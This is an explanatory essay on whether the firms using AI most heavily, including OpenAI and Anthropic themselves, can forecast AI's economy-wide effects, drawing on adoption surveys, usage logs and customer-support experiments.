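# Using the Highest-Adopting Firms Today as a Proxy for Economy-Wide AI Effects

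## What does it mean to read the economy's future from today's heaviest AI users?

Businesses use artificial intelligence very unevenly. At a few firms, many of them in software, employees hand AI a large part of the day's work. At most firms, nobody uses it, or employees use it only occasionally for small tasks such as editing an email. Economists, journalists and AI companies often treat the heavy adopters as a preview of everyone else, expecting AI to eventually change output and staffing across the economy as it has at these firms. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own engineers partly because their experience might be an "instructive harbinger of broader societal transformation", and OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* presents research on OpenAI's own staff as "a leading indicator".

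Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Some firms already use AI intensively.
2. Something happened to those firms. They produced more per worker, say, or hired fewer juniors.
3. Other firms will come to use AI as these firms do.
4. So the same thing will happen to the economy.

Accurate observations of the heaviest AI users can still lead to a wrong forecast for the whole economy, because the forecast also depends on how many firms follow them, how much the followers gain, and what happens meanwhile to firms that never follow.

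### Why anyone starts from the leaders

The obvious alternative is to wait for national statistics, which are slow. Goldschlag reviews the US agencies' data in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The Annual Business Survey, a large and detailed survey of firms, included AI questions in its 2023 round. Those questions covered 2020 to 2022, and the Census Bureau released the answers in autumn 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the data almost entirely predate it. The monthly household survey used for employment figures by occupation has no questions about AI.

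Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. For the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But this core yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a firm used AI or what resulted.

The other difficulty is that light use dilutes the average effect across firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average effect across firms like these will be close to zero whether AI's eventual effect is large or small, so studying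 the effects of heavy use requires looking at heavy users.

### Six terms

Adoption means whether a firm uses AI at all. A bakery whose owner asked a chatbot last week to word a window sign has adopted AI. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78% of businesses, depending on who asked whom and how. When the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, the share of firms answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with a presidential order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, estimates from spending records that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are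 using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that Ramp's series leaves out free tools, AI built into other software, and how intensively firms use what they pay for.

Intensity is how much a firm uses AI. A bakery that lets AI take every phone order, plan the flour purchases and write the staff rota counts once in the adoption figures, just like a bakery that uses it far less. There is no agreed measure of intensity. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses four, even with access to OpenAI's internal records on business customers: messages per employee, active users per employee, messages per active user, and the volume of text the models generated per employee. Among US public companies, bigger firms were more likely to adopt OpenAI's enterprise product, but those that did used it less per employee than smaller adopters. Ranking firms by adoption can therefore give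 quite different leaders from ranking them by intensity.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The bakery's bookkeeper is highly exposed and its baker hardly at all, and this would still be true if the owner banned AI. Researchers rely on exposure because official employment data don't record AI use. The Stanford "canaries" research on young workers, for instance, sorts jobs by exposure. Actual use differs widely between occupations and between tasks, according to worker surveys in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026).

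The effect on adopters is how much AI changed outcomes at the firms that chose to use it, compared with what would have happened without it. If a bakery's sales rose 10% in the year it adopted AI, and would have risen 6% anyway because the street got busier, the effect is 4 percentage points. Researchers can't observe the 6%, so they estimate it, usually from similar firms that did not adopt AI. Managers' impressions are a poor substitute. In a survey of nearly 750 financial executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found an average perceived labour productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025, but the changes in revenue and headcount that the executives attributed to AI implied a gain of roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector. Laboratory-style trials measure something different again. Imas notes in *What is the impact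 of AI on productivity?* that participants in these trials are often told to use the tool and trained on it, while ordinary employees may get neither instruction nor training.

The average effect is how much AI would change outcomes across all firms if all of them used it. Reading glasses are a fair comparison. People who buy them see much better; hand a pair to everybody on the street and the average improvement is small, because most people did not need them. Statisticians write the two quantities as follows, in the notation of EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*:

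- effect on adopters = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]
- average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is a firm's outcome with AI, and Y(0) is its outcome without it. E is the average, and "Z = 1" restricts that average to firms that adopted AI. In this notation, a firm's outcome doesn't depend on what other firms do, but competitors often affect each other's outcomes.

A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The electric motor, for example, was used in lifts and sewing machines and later made the household refrigerator possible. If AI is one, a software company's experience with it may be relevant to a bakery. A specialized tool, such as a dentist's drill, would not support that inference. Chatterji and colleagues found employees in every major industry group using ChatGPT for writing, research, planning, data analysis, legal work and finance. They consider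 this breadth consistent with a general-purpose technology for office work, though their data cover little beyond office work.

### The formula

Getting from the leaders to the economy takes one line of arithmetic:

economy-wide effect = (share of the economy that adopts × average effect on those adopters) + effects on everyone else

In symbols:

E = s × A + (1 − s) × N

Here s is the share of the economy that has adopted by the date of the forecast, A is the average effect on those adopters, and N is the average effect on firms that have not adopted. N can be negative if adopters take customers from non-adopters, or positive if adopters sell them cheaper supplies. The same formula applies to output or jobs, with A and N measured accordingly.

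The share of firms using AI is the easiest of the three to measure, though it depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion (2026)*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Businesses also predict their own adoption fairly well over short horizons. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, about 9% of firms surveyed in early 2025 expected to be using AI six months later, and actual adoption at midyear was in line with that forecast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a later forecast of 20% to 23% for the following six months, and actual adoption reached 24.6% by early October.

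A is harder because it is an average over every adopter at the forecast date, including firms that have barely started, not just the leaders. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) breaks the term down further. It proposes that a country's total effect is the number of AI applications of each type multiplied by that type's effect, summed over all types. On this account, an application that only copies what is already standard elsewhere has no effect, so two countries with identical adoption rates could see very different results. This is a framework, not a measurement, and the claim that copying has no effect seems too strong. But the mix of applications matters even under much weaker assumptions.

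N is the term that goes missing. Most studies compare adopters with similar non-adopters, so what they measure is the gap between the two groups, D = A − N. Substitute that into the formula and it becomes

E = s × D + N

A forecaster who multiplies the leaders' measured advantage (D) by the share of firms expected to adopt (s) implicitly assumes that N, the effect common to adopters and non-adopters, is zero. Economists call this the "missing intercept", and Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, finds the same mistake in well-known estimates of how Chinese imports affected American jobs. More data of the same kind will not fix it, because subtracting one group's outcomes from the other's removes any effect they share.

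In a hypothetical economy of 100 equal-sized firms, ten use AI intensively. A careful study finds that their output grew by 10 percentage points more than that of comparable firms without AI. Every line of this table is compatible with that finding.

| What happens next | Firms using AI | Average effect on adopters | Average effect on the rest | Economy-wide effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latecomers gain exactly what the leaders gained | 50 | +10% | 0 | +5% |
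| The 40 latecomers gain only 2.5% each | 50 | +4% | 0 | +2% |
| Few firms follow by the forecast date | 20 | +10% | 0 | +2% |
| All that adopters gain, their rivals lose | 50 | +5% | −5% | 0 |
| AI improves and every adopter gains 20% | 50 | +20% | 0 | +10% |

If rivals lose everything that adopters gain, the difference in growth between the two groups gives no information about total growth. In an economy of 100 equal-sized firms with ten adopters today, each adopter might grow 9% while each of the other 90 firms shrinks 1%. The gap is 10 points, but total growth is zero. With 50 adopters, each adopter grows 5% and each of the others shrinks 5%, so the gap is still 10 points and total growth is still zero. Once all 100 firms have adopted, there are no rivals left to take customers from, and no firm has gained anything.

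Minton and Mulligan (2024) prove a general version of this in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*. The adopters' true gain is a weighted average of the measured gap and the effect of everyone adopting. When few firms have adopted, nearly all the weight tends to fall on the gap, as with the 9% above. The leaders' gains therefore look most like a clean result early on, when they are least informative about the whole market. The damage to rivals is also hardest to detect then, because a loss of 1% spread over 90 firms is easily lost among ordinary ups and downs.

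### What has to be true

For the leaders' experience to carry over to the economy, four conditions have to hold.

1. Later adopters resemble the leaders. They have similar work to hand over and similar people to do it with, so AI is worth about as much to them.
2. Later adopters make the same accompanying changes. If the leaders retrained staff, cleaned up their data and rearranged jobs around the software, the followers do so too.
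3. They adopt within the period of the forecast. A claim about 2030 needs them to be using AI as the leaders do by 2030, and a licence nobody opens does not count.
4. The leaders' gains are not their rivals' losses. Albrecht's image for this is a concert, where one person who stands up gets a better view, and when everyone stands nobody does.

The first two conditions concern A, the third concerns s, and the fourth concerns N. Each can fail without the others failing, and the size of a failure can differ between output and jobs.

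A fifth problem can push the error the other way. AI keeps improving before other firms adopt it, so studies of the leaders measure the effects of older tools. Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the strongest models its engineers had, and noted when it published the results that December that capabilities had already advanced. Firms that adopt later start with better tools and may gain more from them than the early users did.

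## Which firms use AI most, and how far ahead are they?

Researchers can look for the firms that use AI most by surveying employers, surveying workers, checking what companies pay for, or measuring how much text an AI provider's models write for each customer. Each method identifies a different group of firms.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey of employers, 18% of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

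### Firms, workers and payments

Part of the spread arises because some figures count firms and others count people. If nineteen cafés have five staff each, one hospital has 400, and only the hospital uses AI, then 5% of the employers use it, but 81% of the workers have an employer that does. Jobs in the American economy are distributed in roughly this way. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and together provide about a quarter of the jobs, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees provide 56%.

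Firm size probably explains less of the gap between 18% and 78% than the considerable share Allen attributes to it. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to only 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the other 46 points presumably come from how the questions are worded and who answers them. The Census Bureau first worded its question to ask only about significant use, and Allen suspects that respondents may still read it that way. About one respondent in ten answers "do not know". Executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The Census sample also has a weakness, since only about 10% of the businesses that received the detailed AI questions answered them, though that still amounted to 117,000 businesses.

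The Census figures also look too low as a guide to what workers do. Firms that told the Bureau their workers used AI for some task employ 41% of workers, and in the household survey, 41% of all workers used it. Both figures can be right only if nearly every employee of those firms uses AI, which is implausible. The person who fills in the form at a large company may not know whether colleagues use chatbots. The Atlanta survey's narrower figure, which counts only firms that use language models (the technology behind chatbots), is easier to reconcile with the household survey. Those firms employ 54% of the workforce.

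Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's payment records had adopted AI in September 2026, more than double the Census rate that autumn. Ramp covers only its own customers and counts a subscription as adoption even if nobody uses it. Benaich also cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. More than a third of those respondents worked at companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

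The choice of measure also reorders the industries. Finance and manufacturing come close to swapping places:

| Measure | Industry in front | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers using AI (Census Bureau, winter 2025–26) | Information, professional services and finance lead | Among the leaders | Among the laggards |
| Businesses paying for AI (Ramp, September 2026) | Information | 2nd of 7 | 3rd of 7 |
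| Adoption of ChatGPT (OpenAI, mid-2026) | Arts, entertainment and recreation | 2nd of 8 | 6th of 8 |
| Intensity of ChatGPT use (OpenAI, mid-2026) | Manufacturing | 8th of 8 | 1st of 8 |

OpenAI's data cover only its own customers, and manufacturers that buy ChatGPT may not be typical. Still, Census data suggest that the odd result is at least partly real. When the Bureau widened its question beyond AI used in production, reported adoption rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services. Manufacturers evidently use a lot of their AI in the office rather than on the production line.

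Firm size also complicates the choice of proxy. In Willison's chart of Census results up to early October 2026, which averages six surveys at a time, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of those with one to four. A forecaster who chose firms by adoption rate would therefore study the largest ones, while one who chose by ChatGPT use per employee would study smaller public companies.

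Which employees use ChatGPT most depends on whether one counts users or messages. Managers and directors are the largest group of users at the average firm, about 24% of those active in a given week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. But early-career staff who use it send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, and managers send fewer than average.

### Many users, few uses

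By the Census Bureau's measure, very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI most. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 50% to 60% of them reported using it in at least one business function, compared with 18% of all firms. Weighted by employment, the range for these very large firms is 60% to 70%.

Most firms that used AI in at least one function did not use it in many. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. This works out to only about 8% of all American firms using AI in four or more functions. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% mentioned writing or editing, about half mentioned looking things up, and 65% reported three tasks or fewer. Of the firms that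 had replaced any human tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

A study that sorts firms into Census adopters and non-adopters mostly compares firms that use AI for some drafting and searching with firms that do not. A small difference between them is weak evidence about what happens when a company hands whole processes over to AI.

A survey of workers found a similar pattern. In a St. Louis Fed working paper, Bick and colleagues showed respondents the ten most important tasks of their detailed occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they regularly did and which of those generative AI helped with. Adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, particularly in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. The paper describes current use as "widespread but shallow" because people in many occupations use AI for many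 tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI.

That last finding makes it harder to learn about an occupation from its heaviest users, because two accountants with the same duties may differ more in their use of AI than accountants differ on average from lawyers. Bick and colleagues conclude that who adopts AI may matter as much as which tasks it can help with. Many adopters also don't use AI daily. In the household survey that Allen reports, 41% of workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

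Exposure scores and chat logs are cheaper ways to find the leading occupations, but both have problems. Exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the scores used. Clerical jobs, for example, have high exposure scores but modest use, perhaps because of privacy rules and limited technical skills. In chat logs, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall into the category "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official description includes that task. The classification uses only the text, not the user's job, so it can't distinguish a lawyer revising a contract or a scientist revising a paper from an editor. Ranking occupations by chat logs would therefore put editors near the top and miss much of the use by lawyers and scientists.

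### OpenAI's frontier firms

Usage logs better measure how intensively firms use AI. Each month OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. Output tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model writes. OpenAI calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and compares them with "typical firms", those between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

In January 2026, frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, and in June they generated 8.3 times as many. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. Nearly all of that difference between industries comes from frontier firms. Typical firms generate similar numbers of tokens per user whatever their industry, and their use grew only 1.9 to 2.8 times over the past year.

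OpenAI's data do not show that "the firms furthest along are pulling away", as the company says, because it draws up a new list of frontier firms every month. Suppose it had ten customers. In January, nine generate 100,000 tokens per user and the tenth, in the middle of a big software migration, generates 260,000. By June the migration is over and that firm is back at 100,000, but another has started a project that takes it to 830,000. The top firm's usage has gone from 2.6 times that of the others to 8.3 times, yet no firm has been ahead in both months. The real frontier is surely more stable than this, but measuring how stable would require following January's top customers through to June.

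New customers can also widen the gap. If many of them start with light use, median use falls while the top firms continue as before.

Chatterji and colleagues followed fixed groups, though for other purposes and over an earlier period. Total output tokens among ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output tokens rose about fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025, so those firms account for about half of the total increase. Growth sped up in early 2026 for old and new customers at the same time, which suggests better products, or some other change that reached everyone, more than firms slowly learning with experience. These figures don't establish that the heaviest users of 2025 grew fastest.

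The ranking also counts only active users. A company where 40 programmers run AI all day and 5,000 colleagues never log in can be a frontier firm and rank above a company where every employee uses the chatbot every hour. The second company is probably more useful to study for a preview of AI's effects on a whole workforce.

The programmers' tokens come largely from AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and checking results. Agents process far more text than chatbots, which mostly answer questions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 17.3% of users at OpenAI's business customers had used Codex, the company's agent, in the preceding 28 days, and that Codex produced 63.3% of those customers' output tokens. Codex users therefore generated at least eight times as many output tokens per person as other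 users. A firm's place in the ranking thus depends heavily on how many of its users have moved from the chatbot to the agent, and much of the gap between firms may reflect that switch.

Token use can grow without a matching growth in output. OpenAI itself notes that a short answer can be valuable and a long one nearly worthless. An agent that succeeds on its third attempt also writes more tokens than one that succeeds on its first. A high token count does show that people have delegated a good deal of work, so it is a reasonable way to find firms to study, though not a substitute for studying them.

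### Inside the AI companies

AI companies are further ahead than the frontier firms. Johnston and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, used June 2026 figures to compare AI use by the company's staff with use by outside organisations and by individuals on personal accounts.

| | OpenAI staff | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
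| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved, reusable set of instructions that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The token shares in the second row make other organisations look closer to OpenAI than they are. Among engineers at the organisations with good job-title data, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but the average engineer's share was 26.8%, because a minority of heavy users generated most of the tokens. For legal staff the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Growth rates can also make adoption look more widespread than it is. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs grew 108-fold between February and June, against fivefold in engineering, but legal use started so low that most corporate lawyers could still never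 have opened Codex.

Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is "not representative of the typical organization today" but shows "what agentic AI use may look like in the future" when little stands in the way of adoption. Its staff know the models well, have training and management support, often work close to the systems under development, and have no usage quotas.

The prediction depends on other companies following OpenAI's path, and the case that they will rests on OpenAI's recent past. In the second half of 2025, its usage looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026, with engineers using the agent and other departments lagging. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. If other companies are on the same path half a year behind, their lawyers and recruiters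 should have made a similar jump in the second half of 2026, and the 17.3% should have climbed steeply.

The case against starts from the same jump, which coincided with an internal campaign to get everybody using Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. Outside firms could buy the same product, but most did not run such a campaign. Johnston and colleagues themselves argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would look similar wherever the model was available. Since it does not, they point to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, skills, and ways of reviewing the agent's work. On that reading, OpenAI differs from other companies in how it works as well as in when it adopted AI, and time alone will not make them alike.

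Price is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days, about the cost of another employee. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. A November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day. OpenAI bears only the cost of running its own models, so it can let staff use AI on tasks that would not be worth the list price. An insurance company would have to decide whether each task was worth that price. Cheaper models would shrink this difference, and most office work needs less computing than AI research does, but at present prices few firms would choose to copy OpenAI's researchers even if they knew how.

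In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated their productivity gain at 50%. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The transcripts partly support these reports, since the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21 in the average transcript between February and August.

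Anthropic called its engineers' experience a "harbinger", but wrote in the same report that its findings "likely don't generalize to other organizations or contexts right now". It also acknowledged that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools and a relatively stable field. Their experience may indicate the direction of change elsewhere without indicating its size or timing. Forecasters need both, and the survey provides no way to convert a 50% gain among Anthropic's engineers into an estimate for an engineering department elsewhere.

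Anthropic stated in a securities filing, reported by the Argentine news site Infobae in October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. OpenAI estimated in its November follow-up that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

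### Code counts, self-reports and sales

Each Anthropic engineer now produces about 45 times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic does not claim that output has risen that much, and its survey suggests one reason the amount of code would grow faster than its value. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Some of that work was valuable exploration, and some was dashboards and small repairs that had not seemed worth an engineer's time. Taking the averages at face value, if output rose from 100 to 150 and Claude was used in 59% of it, then about 24 of the 50 extra units were work that would not have happened otherwise. When code takes less effort to write, it makes sense to write more low-value code, and a count of code includes it along with the rest.

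OpenAI is similarly wary of its own counts, describing the volume of code as easy to measure but hard to interpret because nobody is certain how it relates to research progress. It also expects the tasks agents handle worst to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and an agent reduces that to nothing, the researcher can complete at most two-thirds more projects, however many lines the agent writes, because the other 60% of the work remains.

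Measures of activity have the same limitation. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it produces. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

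Self-reports have different weaknesses. Anthropic recruited about half of its respondents through posts on internal message channels, where enthusiasts are more likely to reply. It wrote directly to 207 others, and 31% answered. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was not anonymous, since it asked for names. It asked people at an AI company how useful its product was to them and how useful they recalled it being a year earlier. It collected the share of work in 20-point bands, so the averages of 28% and 59% look more exact than they are. Anthropic lists most of these problems and cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

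At Anthropic, merged pull requests (code changes that colleagues have accepted) per engineer per day rose 67% when engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This measure is separate from the survey, and the increase is roughly in line with the 50% that people reported there. But it includes changes of any size, so the small repairs that Claude makes easier would raise it quickly.

Counts of completed tasks come closer to measuring work. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The 46% success rate for October excludes that help, so it is more informative. The rate varied by type of task, from 79%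 for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Its main weakness is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They hold back tasks they think are hopeless, which raises the rate, and try harder ones as the agents improve, which lowers it.

One of OpenAI's more modest indicators, use of an internal help channel, may be harder to inflate. Researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to the channel, but they posted there less and less in 2026. One support team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI did not find that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. The decline is weak evidence about the pace of research, but it indicates that agents took over a job that colleagues used to do.

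Both companies sell the product whose effects they report. OpenAI's enterprise bulletin compares weekly use of plugins, which connect its agent to a company's own software, at typical firms (9% of users), frontier firms (21%) and OpenAI itself (95%). It presents the last figure as a sign of how much further customers could go, and offers each customer a personalised comparison. Anthropic wrote its 45-fold figure for investors. The counts are probably accurate, since they come from logs and a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risk. Commercial interest could more easily have affected the choice of what to count and the use of phrases like "pulling away". OpenAI also has reasons to publish other than sales. It released the September figures as a contribution to public debate about the risks of automating AI research, and included the human interventions.

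The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these numbers comes from comparing people who had the tools with similar people who did similar work at the same time without them. That gap would remain even if an organization with no stake in the results had collected all the numbers.

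## What has AI done in customer support?

Economists have run several studies comparing customer support workers who had AI with similar workers who did not. The field is well suited to these studies because companies record and score every conversation, which also makes the work unusually easy to hand to AI.

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support workers at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Nearly nine in ten worked outside the US, mostly in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in chats that typically took about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, before ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant company documentation. Workers could send, edit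 or ignore its suggestions, and customers never dealt with the AI directly.

### A gain of 15%

Workers had to attend a three-hour training session before getting the assistant. Only two people ran the sessions, and the budget limited the number of users, so members of the same team started at different times. In October 2020 an average of 5% of a team's active workers had access, and by January 2021 the average was 70%.

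Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, against 1.7 for workers who never got it. This 47% gap greatly overstates the tool's effect, because the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour and support workers get faster with experience anyway. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each worker's output after getting access with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it, and adjusting for time in the job. They estimated that the assistant raised output by 0.30 issues an hour, or 15.2%.

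Most of the gain was in speed. The average chat length fell by 3.7 minutes, from 43, and workers handled more chats at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution, 82% at the start, barely changed, as did customer satisfaction.

Managers chose who went first, and they may have favoured their stronger workers. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated the gain using the date when the first person in a worker's team got access instead of the worker's own date. The estimate rose to 0.55 issues an hour, so favouritism probably did not inflate the 15%. (Some accounts of the study give 14%, which comes from a 2023 version. The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 has 15%.)

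### Who gained, and why

The gains varied widely with workers' skill and experience. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth saw no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. People in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while people with more than a year in the job saw no gain. Newcomers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

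Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. The company that built it trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, who tend, for example, to ask more questions before proposing a solution. Its suggested replies give newcomers the benefit of other people's years of experience, but mostly repeat methods that top performers already use. Top performers may also accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply.

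Three findings support this explanation. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least, although people may follow suggestions more when they have more to gain from them. When the software crashed, workers who had used the assistant for a few months and followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. Workers who had often ignored the suggestions did not. Crashes were rare, though, so these estimates are imprecise.

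### From suggesting replies to answering customers

Two later experiments gave workers newer assistants. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly assigned access among workers who handle refunds, returns and delivery problems on its Taobao marketplace. With the assistant, workers finished chats faster and customers gave higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The workers with the lowest ratings beforehand gained most, as in the American study. Ratings fell for workers in the top fifth, and more of their customers came back. This may be because Taobao workers handle several chats at once, and the top performers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

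*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, also found mixed results in a year-long experiment with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. AI-suggested replies made workers faster and customers friendlier in some chats, but worked badly when the company had already let the customer down and the worker had to fix the problem.

In all of these experiments, a person wrote or approved every message. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that talked directly to Taobao's customers. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the system, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Alibaba let the AI take only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. A monitoring program called in the supervisor when the AI got stuck or the customer grew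 frustrated, and supervisors could also step in unprompted.

The AI finished 35% of its chats without help. The table compares each kind of AI-handled chat with similar chats that a person handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customer came back within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.86 | No clear change |
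| Program called in a person because the AI was stuck | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Person stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | −0.52 | Possibly a little less often |
| Program called in a person because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 50% longer | −0.93 | 6 points more often |

(Wang and colleagues read their coefficients, which are in logarithms, directly as percentages. That gives 64.6% for the first row. The table converts them.)

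Customers disliked the chats that the AI finished alone, yet they returned with the same problem no more often than other customers. Wang and colleagues infer that the AI solved problems about as well as people did but that its manner put customers off. Ratings averaged over all of a worker's chats did not change significantly, because the supervisors earned ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they still handled themselves. They also switched away from those chats less often and finished them 1.8% faster. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

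The AI finished only about 2% of the supervisors' chats by itself (35% of 5.8%), so the experiment is poor evidence that AI could replace support workers in 2024. But it tested a system that Alibaba had developed that May, on customers whom a simpler chatbot had already failed to help. Companies now report much higher shares. The technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic online bank, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 80% of customer sessions end without a handover to a person, and that 70% of those sessions get the top rating, more than when people answered everything. Better models surely explain some of the gap between 35% and 80%, but Lunar also counts every session, including those with easier questions and those where the customer gives up.

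### Counting the jobs

The number of people working in the world's call centres peaked in December 2023 and was 5.3% lower by October 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Revelio compiles workforce data, largely from people's online professional profiles. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline started in high-income countries, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

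Timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused this, because companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and later regretted it. Revelio's comparison with other occupations is more persuasive. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative employment. After ChatGPT launched, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring can't explain that, but some other problem specific to call centres could.

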